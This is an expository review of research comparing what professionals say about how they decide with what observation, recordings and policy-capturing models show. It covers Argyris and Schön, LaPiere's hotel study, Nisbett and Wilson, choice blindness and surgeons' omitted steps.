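# How professionals say they decide and what they are observed to do

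## Interview accounts and observed decisions

Researchers mostly study how professionals make decisions by asking them. They interview radiologists, loan officers or software developers about what they look at and what sways them. An interview account is what a person tells a researcher about how they decide, have decided or will decide. Observed behaviour is what researchers learn by watching the same person at work, recording them or reading the logs kept by their software. The two often agree, but sociologists, psychologists and students of organisations have argued since at least the 1930s about what to conclude when they do not.

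Chris Argyris, an American scholar of organisations, asked a management consultant how he would deal with a disagreement with a client. The consultant said he would first state his own understanding of the disagreement, then negotiate with the client over what kind of data would resolve it. According to Anderson's *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, which retells the case, a tape recording of such a disagreement showed him pressing his own point of view and dismissing the client's. Argyris thought that people design their actions but are often unaware of the design, so he did not conclude that the consultant had lied.

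A firm that trains its junior consultants from the interview will teach them a procedure that its expert does not follow, and anyone who relies on it to find out why clients complain will look in the wrong place. But the tape is not enough either, because it does not record what the consultant was trying to achieve or whether he regarded this client as a special case.

### What a stated strategy commits a person to

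A decision strategy is the rule a person follows in deciding. It covers the cues they look at (a cue is one item of information, such as a test result or an alert), the order in which they look at them, how much each cue counts, when they stop looking and decide, and the exceptions they allow. An account of a strategy needs to specify these parts because a remark like "I look at the whole picture" is compatible with anything the speaker then does. The example of an invented loan officer, who gives more detail than most people would, shows how behaviour can contradict a claim about each part.

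| Part | What she says | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | "I use income, debt and credit history." | She decides differently on applicants who match on all three but live in different districts. |
| Order | "I start with income." | In screen recordings she opens the credit file first. |
| Weights | "Credit history counts most." | High earners with poor credit histories regularly get loans, and low earners with good ones do not. |
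| Stopping rule | "If I see a recent default, I stop there and refuse." | She finds the default and goes on reading. |
| Exceptions | "Unless there is a guarantor." | She approves applicants with a recent default and no guarantor. |

These claims have to be checked against different kinds of records. A file of approvals and refusals holds only outcomes, so checking the order in which a professional looked at information, or when they stopped, requires a record of the search itself. Checking the weights they gave to different factors requires many cases and a statistical model, a method called policy capturing. Exceptions are harder to check because a professional who can add them after seeing the evidence can never be shown wrong. The interviewer therefore has to collect them before anyone opens the log.

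### Four comparisons inside "saying and doing"

In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, Small and Cook (2021) split the question of whether people do what they say into four: whether people believe what they say they believe, did what they say they did, would do what they say they would do, and were moved to act by what they say moved them. Observation provides evidence on all four, but much more on some than on others.

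Observation is most useful for checking what people say they have done. In a 1989 study of household labour by Arlie Hochschild and Anne Machung, Dorothy Sims told the researchers that she and her husband shared all the housework and childcare. Over dinner, her husband asked her when she wanted him to put the baby to bed. After a long silence, she glanced at the researcher and slowly asked her husband, "So, what do we think?" Hochschild and Machung took his question as a sign that she usually decided. Small and Cook note that the scene corrects her account of the facts but does not explain why the couple divided the work as they did. It is also only one dinner, and Sims visibly adjusted her behaviour to the guest at the table, as people may do whenever they are observed.

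Researchers can also find out by observation whether a person's prediction was right, if they wait and the circumstance the person had in mind occurs. Often it does not occur, or it takes a form nobody described in the interview.

Sechrest (2010) remarks in *Not all attitudes are created equal* that attitudes are inferred only from behaviour, and that answering a question is behaviour as well. A researcher who compares an interview with a recording therefore has two pieces of indirect evidence about a belief. The person may not even hold one settled belief. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, revive an example from the sociologists Dean and Whyte in which a young housewife favours careful budgeting in an interview, then goes shopping with a friend she feels some rivalry with and buys a dress that breaks the budget. Dean and Whyte saw no sense in asking whether the interview or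 the purchase revealed her real attitude, since both depended on the situation.

Motive is the hardest of the four. Small and Cook give the example of a journal reviewer who recommends rejecting a paper and writes a report on its flaws. The editor can see the recommendation, but not whether the reviewer was motivated by the flaws, professional envy or a theoretical agenda. The reviewer may even have arrived at the recommendation only by writing the report. Some acts have no motive of the kind an interviewer is looking for. Small and Cook call an act "motivated" only if the person reflected on its motives beforehand, and they think most acts probably don't meet that definition.

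Observers also have difficulty identifying decisions not to act, because they see only that nothing happened. A physician who leaves an on-screen warning unanswered may have judged it irrelevant or never noticed it, and the log entry is the same in either case. Small and Cook argue that only an interview can establish whether such a non-action was a decision. They add that people subject to someone else's power, such as employees in front of their bosses, often change their behaviour in order to hide what they think. Professionals whose managers can read the logs are in that position.

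### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön set out a vocabulary for the consultant's case in *Theory in Practice* (1974). It grew out of teaching, when they were considering how to make a group of trainee administrators more effective in school reform. In a passage that Gall reproduces in notes on the book, they suggested that people have trouble learning new theories of action largely because they already have others, which determine what they do. An espoused theory is the rule a professional states when asked, in their words the theory "to which he gives allegiance". A theory-in-use is the rule that would explain what he does. The biographical essay *Chris Argyris* quotes their comparison of a theory-in-use to a grammar, which speakers follow without being able to recite.

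Anderson stresses that the contrast is between two theories, not between theory and practice. The consultant on the tape was competently following another rule, roughly "keep control of the problem yourself", rather than simply lapsing from his own under pressure. Argyris and Schön describe such a rule by its governing variables (the values a person tries to keep within an acceptable range), the action strategies that serve them, and the consequences, intended or not. Anderson gives the example of a woman who wants to suppress conflict and appear competent. In a dispute she says as little as possible. The others eventually drop the subject, as she intended, but the dispute stays unresolved and is likely to come back, which she did not intend.

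Argyris went on to make the much bolder claim that theories-in-use hardly vary from person to person, even though espoused theories vary a great deal. Virtually everyone in his studies acted on what he called Model I, whose values include winning, suppressing negative feelings and achieving the purpose as one defines it oneself, and whose main strategy is to control the situation unilaterally. Most of the same people espoused Model II, which emphasizes valid information, free choice and shared control. Such a uniform finding needs replication by outsiders, but according to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris and his associates did the vast bulk of the research, and Anderson knew of no tests by anyone else.

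The distinction is useful without the claim, but it carries a risk. A researcher constructs a theory-in-use to fit the behaviour rather than observing it directly, and several rules can fit the same tape: the consultant may always take control, or only with clients he thinks are bluffing, or only when the meeting is running late. Gall remarks that Argyris and Schön tend not to define their terms formally, which leaves the choice among such rules to the analyst's judgement. Breaking the inferred rule into cues, order, weights, stopping point and exceptions, as with the stated rule, at least makes clear which further cases would distinguish between the possible rules.

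### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

The study that nearly everyone in this literature cites concerned hotel and restaurant keepers. Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, had earlier asked people in France and England whether they would admit non-white guests, and had then looked at the policies of hotels in the two countries. The answers and the policies lined up, with more English hotels than French ones excluding such guests. But a policy is itself a statement, so LaPiere had compared words with words. (Anyone who checks an interview against the organisation's written procedure is doing the same.)

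Between 1930 and 1932 LaPiere observed conduct by travelling widely in the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when the law restricted Chinese immigration and prejudice was open. The university lecture *Attitudes and Behaviour* gives the figures. The party visited 67 places to sleep and 184 places to eat, 251 in all. Only one, a "rather inferior auto-camp", turned them away. In 72 of the restaurants and cafés, LaPiere judged that they were treated better than ordinary guests. Six months after each visit he posted a questionnaire asking whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. He put the same question to establishments the couple had never visited and again received 128 replies, of which 113 were no, 14 were unsure and one was yes. The visits had therefore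 probably not changed the answers much.

The missing replies cannot explain the gap either. Even if every establishment that didn't answer would have said yes, the 118 written refusals would still amount to 47% of all the places visited, whereas only one place, or 0.4%, refused in person.

Researchers disagree about what the gap means. Jerolmack and Khan treat it as a classic warning against the "attitudinal fallacy", inferring how people act in a situation from what they say about it. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, think that most readers have misunderstood the finding. LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so on his own terms he had shown that a questionnaire measures attitudes poorly, not that attitudes and behaviour disagree. This seems the better reading, and it is a narrower result than "people do not do what they say".

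Even the narrower result rests on a loose comparison. A desk clerk or waiter dealt with the couple, while an owner or manager probably answered the letter, so the contradiction may be between two people who each behaved consistently. The letter also described a different situation. Icek Ajzen and colleagues objected in 1970 that LaPiere had asked about members of a race, while the people at the desk had met a well-dressed, well-spoken, pleasant couple accompanied by an educated white American. LaPiere had anticipated part of this objection and let the couple go in without him, and they received service 31 times in his absence. This addresses the possible effect of his presence, but not that of the couple's clothes, charm and unaccented English.

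### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each of these flaws translates into something to check before declaring that an account and a behaviour conflict.

An interview account and the decisions it is compared with should come from the same person. In organisations they can easily come from different people, as when the head of a department gives the interview and junior staff produce most of the log.

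Interview accounts and observed decisions should concern the same kind of case, because attitudes predict behaviour better when the question closely matches the behaviour. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), as reported in *Attitudes and Behaviour*, compared married women's attitudes with their use of oral contraceptives over the following two years. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, attitudes to birth control in general correlated with use at 0.08, attitudes to oral contraceptives at 0.32, attitudes to using them at 0.53, and attitudes to using them during the next two years at 0.57. Nearly all of the increase came from naming the object and the act. Even the most closely matched question left about two thirds of the variation in behaviour unexplained (0.57 squared is 0.32).

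The interview and the observed decisions should concern the same period. The six-month gap between LaPiere's visits and his letters was probably the smallest problem with his study, since attitudes seldom change that fast, and specifying the two-year period in the contraceptive study raised the correlation by only 0.04. Professionals' strategies may be less stable than attitudes. A new guideline or a software update can make last year's log a poor check on this year's interview.

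The interview account and the observed record should also count the same thing. LaPiere compared each establishment's general policy with a single visit, and a manager who turns away most Chinese guests does not contradict himself by admitting one couple. Respondents also decide for themselves what to count. Small and Cook describe a 2017 study by Philip Brenner of people who overreported how often they attended religious services. When he asked about the discrepancy, they explained that they had included Bible study, weddings and funerals, and had picked an earlier period to report on. Similarly, a doctor using alert software might receive 40 alerts about ten patients, act on one alert for each of four patients and dismiss the rest. She could truthfully tell an interviewer that she acts on alerts for four patients in ten, while an analyst counting alerts would find that she dismisses 90%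 of them.

By these standards, Argyris's consultant is a better case than LaPiere's hotels. The same man gave the account and appears on the tape, which records the kind of disagreement he had described. But only one meeting was recorded, and his rule was about all of them. A few more tapes would show whether he departs from his rule habitually or did so only that once.

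## What experts can report about their own thinking

If further tapes showed Argyris's consultant taking control of every disagreement, they would establish what he does but not explain how an intelligent man with no reason to lie could be wrong about something he does every week. People sometimes adjust their accounts to look good. But psychologists have also found ways that an expert trying hard to be accurate can misdescribe a decision, and these affect different parts of the decision strategy.

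### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own judgements are usually making an educated guess. The argument of these two American psychologists runs roughly as follows:

1. An experimenter who varies one factor and holds everything else constant can find out whether that factor affects people's judgements.
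2. When the experimenter asks the same people what influenced them, they often leave out factors that did and name factors that did not.
3. They still answer readily, so their answers must come from somewhere.
4. Outsiders who have only read a short description of the situation, and are openly guessing, give much the same answers.
5. If the people who made the judgement do no better than the outsiders, there is no need to suppose that they consulted anything private. Both groups probably drew on shared beliefs about what usually causes what.

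Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and used his own memory of this one only to check quickly that his six worst enemies had not come. His explanation may well be right, but only because a general belief about parties happens to fit this one.

"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) includes a survey of shoppers as evidence that people overlook real influences on their choices. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no,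 usually with a worried look at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the comparison with outsiders. They gave women the file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre and independently varied five things: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each of the five had influenced each rating. The outsiders, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for the person. The table gives the correlations.

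| Rating | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers accurately reported what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). People generally expect good credentials to make a person seem intelligent. Most people have no ready theory of what makes a stranger seem flexible, and the readers' reports about their flexibility ratings were worthless. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

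If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people can learn little from introspection about how much weight they give each cue in a decision, and they miss some cues entirely because using them would seem absurd. A radiologist asked about a scan is unlikely to mention the one she read just before it, but contrast with the previous case is the kind of influence Nisbett and Wilson expected people to miss. They accepted that a person knows what she was attending to and what she was trying to do, usually better than an observer does. Their argument therefore gives no particular reason to doubt a loan officer who says that she opened the credit file first.

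They also expected professionals to do better than shoppers. They thought admissions officers and car mechanics should be reasonably accurate about how much weight they give each factor, because their training specifies what ought to count and colleagues correct them when they stray. Someone who wants to know how admissions officers decide can use an accurate answer whether it comes from introspection or from a training course. But if practice has drifted away from the training, officers may sincerely describe what they were taught instead of how they now decide.

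### What the experiments can show

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we cannot infer from their experiments how often people are wrong about ordinary decisions. They were not very good at picking such situations, because their own predictions about which factors would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

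Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published a reply in 1978. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they thought Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their case in an unfalsifiable form.

The Nisbett and Bellows experiment illustrates the statistical complaint. Each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each thing that varied in the file, so the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.85 to 0.90, nearly the whole possible range. The averages also don't show how individuals differed. If the spilled coffee made half the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less, the average effect would be zero, and a woman who correctly reported that it had influenced her would count as mistaken. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody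 knows what influenced any one of them. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson named a result that would count against their theory, namely reports more accurate than outsiders' guesses, so the charge that nothing could refute it is partly unfair. But when reports are only as accurate as those guesses, the comparison does not always show whether people know their reasons or are inferring them. A driver who stops at a red light knows why she stopped, and any bystander could guess, because the true cause is also the obvious one. Their agreement does not show that the driver was guessing too.

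An experimenter studying why people choose a product wants to know what shifted choices across many shoppers, while a shopper asked why she took a particular pair of stockings gives her own reason. Both answers may be correct. Nisbett and Wilson, who ran the stocking study, suggested that shoppers inspect goods from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later ones. Position would then determine which pair a shopper examined last, and she could be truthfully reporting how she chose when she said that this pair seemed the best made. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out criteria that a test of unawareness should meet, and the stocking study fails at least one of them.

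The evidence still shows that people can be confidently wrong about what influences their judgement, particularly when the influence looks irrelevant, and that their confidence doesn't indicate when they are wrong. It does not show that people have no access to their own thinking, or how often they make these mistakes. In later experiments by Adam Morris and colleagues, people knew fairly well how much weight they gave to different factors.

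### Explaining a choice one did not make

A team at Lund University in Sweden avoided the problem of averages in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

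The researchers excluded two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone, explained the trick and let those who now thought they had noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Counting every kind of detection, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed swaps just as often when the two faces were similar as when they were quite different.

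In most of the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some of these explanations must have been invented, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations drew on the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph was not smiling. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones, so an interviewer could not have told them apart by how sincere they sounded. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted such a swap.

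The effect, which Johansson and colleagues named choice blindness, extends beyond faces. Hall (2010) reported it for the taste and smell of consumer goods. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a thesis at Lund, Vogel found that people miss false feedback even after being told to look for it.

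Applying the percentages to professional work would be a mistake. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything, whereas a lawyer who had spent a week on a case would surely notice if an interviewer handed her the wrong file. An unnoticed swap also doesn't always lead to a false statement. Someone who is handed the photograph they didn't choose may come to like it, and then give honest reasons for a preference they formed seconds ago. This is still a problem for researchers, because the person's account would be accurate about what they think now but wrong about why they made the original decision.

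Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that the problem was the question. "Why did you choose this one?" invites a justification, which people can construct by looking at the photograph in front of them. The team repeated the experiment with 30 students but changed what happened after one of the three swaps. The photograph stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. She asked the student to hear her original question and see the two faces again, then asked how the choice had gone: where the student looked first, what came next, and how he knew he had decided. She never asked why he had made the choice. The student turned the photograph over at the end.

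| Study and method | Swaps | Noticed at once | Noticed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, "why" question | 354 | 13% | 26% at most |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, "why" question | 48 | 10% | 33% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, guided interview | 25 | 32% | 80% |

(The last two totals appear as 46 and 24 elsewhere in the same paper, which changes little.)

The rise from 33% to 80% is impressive, especially since the students in the guided interview had to remember the face for much longer, but it probably overstates the benefit. In 12 of the 20 detections, the student turned the photograph over without any sign of surprise, and the detection came only when the researchers asked about the experiment or revealed the trick. By then, half an hour of questions about a single photograph had made it stand out, and one student identified it as the one the interviewer had asked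 so much about. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues respond that the transcripts can be checked for hints about the faces, but transcripts do not record every hint an interviewer gives. Immediate detection, which is less open to these objections, still tripled, though this result is based on eight cases.

Remembering a face is also different from remembering how one chose it. The guided students gave much more detailed descriptions, averaging about 2,900 words against 208, and described zooming in on a mouth or laying one face over the other like tracing paper. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that these descriptions are reliable because the students who gave them could spot the swap. Nisbett and Wilson could accept that the students spotted it and still reject the inference, since they never denied that people can remember what they saw. Recording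 eye movements, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest, would help to check claims about the order in which students looked at features, but it would not show how much the mouth had influenced the choice.

### Steps that drop out with practice

Unlike the shoppers and students, who were doing something new to them, professionals have often done a task thousands of times, and practice creates a different obstacle to describing how they do it. A beginner keeps the steps of a procedure in mind and carries them out one at a time. With repetition, each step starts to trigger the next, the steps blend together, and the person no longer has to think of them separately. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, describe this as a change from declarative knowledge, meaning facts a person can state, to procedural knowledge, meaning knowing how to do something.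 The skill gets faster, but an expert who later tries to describe it finds few separate steps to remember. Unlike the influence of a stocking's position, the steps the expert leaves out were once familiar to them.

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked each to describe the whole procedure again and add anything he had left out. They then carried out a cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews to take an expert through a task step by step and ask what he does and decides at each point. The team used these interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, such as whether the bowel is clean enough and how hard one can push without causing harm. They then marked in the teaching transcripts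 which items each surgeon had mentioned.

The three surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, mentioned between 46% and 61% of the steps and between 25% and 43% of the decision points. They explained how to carry out between 26% and 50% of the steps.

The surgeons left a lot out, but automatic skill may not explain all of it. The checklist includes obtaining informed consent, which a surgeon might leave unmentioned because it is obvious, and deciding whether to give glucagon, which might not have come up with this patient. Nobody scored the film for what the surgeons did with their hands, so an "omission" is an item missing from the lesson but present in the later interviews, rather than an observed action that the surgeon failed to describe. The checklist also came from the same three surgeons, one analyst did all the interviews, and no second person checked the coding.

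A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a better list to assess three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which the surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and compiled a "gold standard" list of actions and decisions. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to do only 13% of the actions. As in the earlier study, they left out a larger share of the decisions than of the actions, though the list contained only five decisions.

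In the same study, the experts mentioned 20 of the 46 items unprompted at the start of their interviews, and a total of 31 once the interviewer had probed. The 11 added items are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the theory, on which experts have "literally lost access" to the automatic parts of a skill, as Sullivan and colleagues put it. Either those steps had never become fully automatic, or the experts could work out what they must do by imagining themselves doing it. But even with prompting, the experts still left out 15 items, about a third of the list.

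Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Handling the instruments while describing the procedure seemed to help surgeons describe the steps. A structured interview produced a much fuller account than either approach, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the study cannot show whether the method or that surgeon's ability to explain made the difference.

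When experts describe a well-practised task, they mainly leave out steps and the small decisions between them, including the checks they use to decide when to stop or change course. A surgeon teaching colonoscopy may give the main steps in the right order but not mention how he recognises that the scope is looping. A researcher who took his account as a full description of his strategy would conclude that he makes far fewer decisions than he does.

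### Gaps in memory

These difficulties arise even when the decision is fresh. Most interviews take place days or months later, and Nisbett and Wilson thought that delay was perhaps the most important source of error. Seconds after a judgement, people at least remember what was in front of them and have some chance of naming the right cause. Later, they may have forgotten the cue, or may falsely remember one because it would have made sense.

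People can also misremember their earlier opinions as matching their current ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who agreed with one another, plus a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the opposite side. Most of those in favour of busing ended up against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned them that they would check these against their records. Students who had not been through a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having been against it, and none of the students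 reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

These were teenagers' opinions rather than professional decisions, and a doctor has notes to consult. But learning how a case turned out changes a professional's beliefs at least as thoroughly as an argument does. A doctor might send home a patient with chest pain and hear the next day that he has had a heart attack. When an interviewer asks her about the case a month later, she may recall a doubt she did not have at the time, or give weight to a symptom she barely noticed. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It distorts her account of how much each factor mattered, and makes the decision look closer or more obvious than it was.

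Someone who has handled many similar cases can fill gaps in her memory of one with what normally happens, without noticing. This is presumably why airline pilots in a simulator remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped the longer people waited to give them.

Experts may misreport the order in which they searched for information, because they can easily reconstruct their usual order and forget a departure from it. A loan officer who normally starts with income will say that she started with income. If a colleague's note about a default sent her to the credit file first on that application, she may have forgotten the note by the time anyone asks.

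## Stated weights and weights inferred from decisions

A screen recording can show which file a loan officer opened first, but not how much the applicant's income counted in the decision. Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to infer the weight of each factor from a person's decisions. They then compare these weights with the ones the person states, and call the agreement between the two self-insight. This method has produced some of the best evidence both that professionals misdescribe their decisions and that people can describe their choices accurately.

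### How policy capturing works

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), a thesis on English magistrates, illustrates the method with a 1996 study by Sensibaugh and Allgeier. In that study, nine juvenile court judges in Ohio had to decide whether pregnant teenagers were mature enough to make their own decision about an abortion.

1. **Choose the cases.** Sensibaugh and Allgeier took six cues from legal guidelines and earlier research, including the girl's age and her understanding of the benefits and risks. They wrote 48 cases that combined these cues in different ways, kept the correlations between cues low so that they could separate the effects, and checked that the cases were still realistic.
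2. **Record the decisions.** Each judge called each girl "mature" or "not mature" and rated how confident the decision was. The researchers combined the two answers into one 14-point scale. Many studies also include a few cases twice, to see whether people decide the same way both times.
3. **Fit a model to each person separately.** The usual model is J = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bkxk + e. J is the judgement, each x is the value of one cue, and each b is the amount by which the judgement changes when that cue goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant b0 is the judgement when every cue is at zero, and e is whatever the cues leave unexplained. For plain yes-or-no decisions, researchers use a related model called logistic regression.
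4. **Turn the coefficients into relative weights.** A coefficient for each dollar of income is not comparable with one for each missed payment, so the researcher first standardises the cues, giving each an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One simple method then divides the size of each coefficient by the total: weight i = |bi| / (|b1| + ... + |bk|).
5. **Ask for the stated weights.** The Ohio judges divided 100 points among the six cues after deciding the cases.

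The model does not always describe people well. The share of variation in a judge's decisions that it explained (R²) ranged from 0.25 to 0.56, so it left 44% unexplained even for the most predictable judge. She may have been inconsistent, used information other than the six cues, or followed a rule that isn't a weighted sum. When the model explains only a quarter of the variation in a judge's decisions, a mismatch between its weights and her stated weights is weak evidence about her self-insight.

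### A loan officer's two rules

Suppose a loan officer rates many applications on a scale where anything above zero means approval. A model fitted to her ratings has a constant of zero and coefficients of 1.4 for credit history, 0.5 for income and 0.1 for low debt. Dividing each coefficient by their total of 2.0 gives relative weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She says her weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Now suppose an applicant has a good credit history, a fairly low income and very heavy debts.

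| Cue (standardised) | Stated weight | Inferred weight | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.50 | 0.70 | +1 |
| Income | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Low debt | 0.20 | 0.05 | −2 |

Her stated rule gives 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.20, so she should refuse the loan. The rule inferred from her decisions gives 0.70 − 0.25 − 0.10 = +0.35, so she will probably approve it. Both rules rank the cues in the same order, so an interviewer who only asked her to rank them would miss the difference.

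The most common measure of self-insight, the correlation between a person's stated and inferred weights, would not reveal the problem either. Here the correlation is above 0.99, because it is not affected by how steeply the weights fall from the first cue to the last, and her overstatement of the importance of debt is an error of that kind. For applicants whose three cues are independent and normally distributed, the two rules would disagree on about one in ten. The heavily indebted applicants among those would be worth finding, even though a bank might not care about the overall rate of disagreement.

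### Brokers, auditors and doctors

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors from published company reports. Both combined the factors configurally to a substantial degree, so the effect of one factor depended on the level of another. A broker might care about rising profits only when a company has little debt, for example, and neither a list of stated weights nor the additive model above can express this. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman proposed a similar analysis to investment researchers in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972). They asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because their sample and cases were limited. According to Dhami's review of later work, such interactions usually account for very little of the variation in people's judgements,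 even though people often say they use them.

Ashton (1974), in *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, found high self-insight among auditors judging a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent error and fraud. *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* also reports high self-insight in both groups it compares. Nisbett and Wilson expected high self-insight in people whose training specifies what should count in a judgment, so these results do not show that the auditors observed their own thinking.

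Doctors are less accurate about the weights they use. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, asked general practitioners how likely they would be to prescribe certain drugs to invented patients. Thirty-three doctors did the task on cholesterol-lowering drugs, 34 the one on preventing migraine and 12 the one on hormone replacement therapy. Each patient's description contained 12 or 13 cues, of which about four influenced the average doctor. The match between stated and inferred weights was moderate, and doctors tended to overstate the weight they gave certain cues.

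The figure of "about four" may be too low, because Harries counted a cue as used only if its coefficient differed significantly from zero. A cue with a small but real influence could fail that test. Still, people's stated weights are commonly more even than the weights inferred from their decisions, as the invented loan officer's were.

Harries also found that the doctors agreed with one another more in their stated policies than in their inferred ones, as one would expect if they were partly describing how a doctor ought to prescribe, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves with shared theories. But perhaps the doctors knew their own policies and were bad at putting numbers on them. Reilly and Doherty, who criticised the usual measure of self-insight in 1992, found that people can recognise their own policy among other people's better than they can state it. Harries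 tested this by giving doctors a recognition task with bar charts of policies, and rejected it as an explanation for why they overrated cues. So the advantage of recognition over recall may not extend to every group or task, but a poor set of stated weights is still weak evidence that someone has no insight into their own decisions.

A better explanation came from a task in which 30 doctors saw only the cues they chose to uncover. The importance they had given each cue matched how often they uncovered it more closely than how much it affected their prescribing. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which reports the task, suggests that what doctors know is how much they attend to each piece of information. A doctor who checks every patient's blood pressure may honestly call it important even if it seldom changes her mind. She would then be reporting how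 much she attends to it, while the analyst measures how much it affects her decisions. An interviewer could ask both "Do you always look at it?" and "When did it last change what you did?"

A cue that affects a decision in two opposing ways can appear to have no effect. The doctors Harries studied prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs only to patients they considered at high risk of heart disease, but some of them decided against prescribing to patients in this group who smoked. Because smoking raises the risk, it could count both for and against the drug for these doctors. A model fitted only to their prescriptions might give smoking a weight near zero, even though a doctor who said it weighed heavily in her decisions would be right.

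### The evidence that people know their weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for trusting stated weights. Its five studies had 1,144 participants in total, all members of the public. In the first three, participants made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes each, such as the size of a home and the traffic nearby. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes. The other used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

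Most earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues fitted that model and models of three shortcuts: choosing on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. The full weighing model fitted best for only 40% of participants.

| Choices | Average correlation of stated and inferred weights | Same, without people who used one attribute | Correct about all three shortcuts |
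|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The third column matters because about half the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute, and anyone who can name that attribute gets a perfect correlation. Without these participants, the correlations fall only slightly. Any error like the loan officer's, which a correlation can miss, was also not large. On a scale from −1 to 1, stated weights differed from inferred ones by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films. People knew less about the shortcuts they had taken, although they did much better than the 17% expected from guessing.

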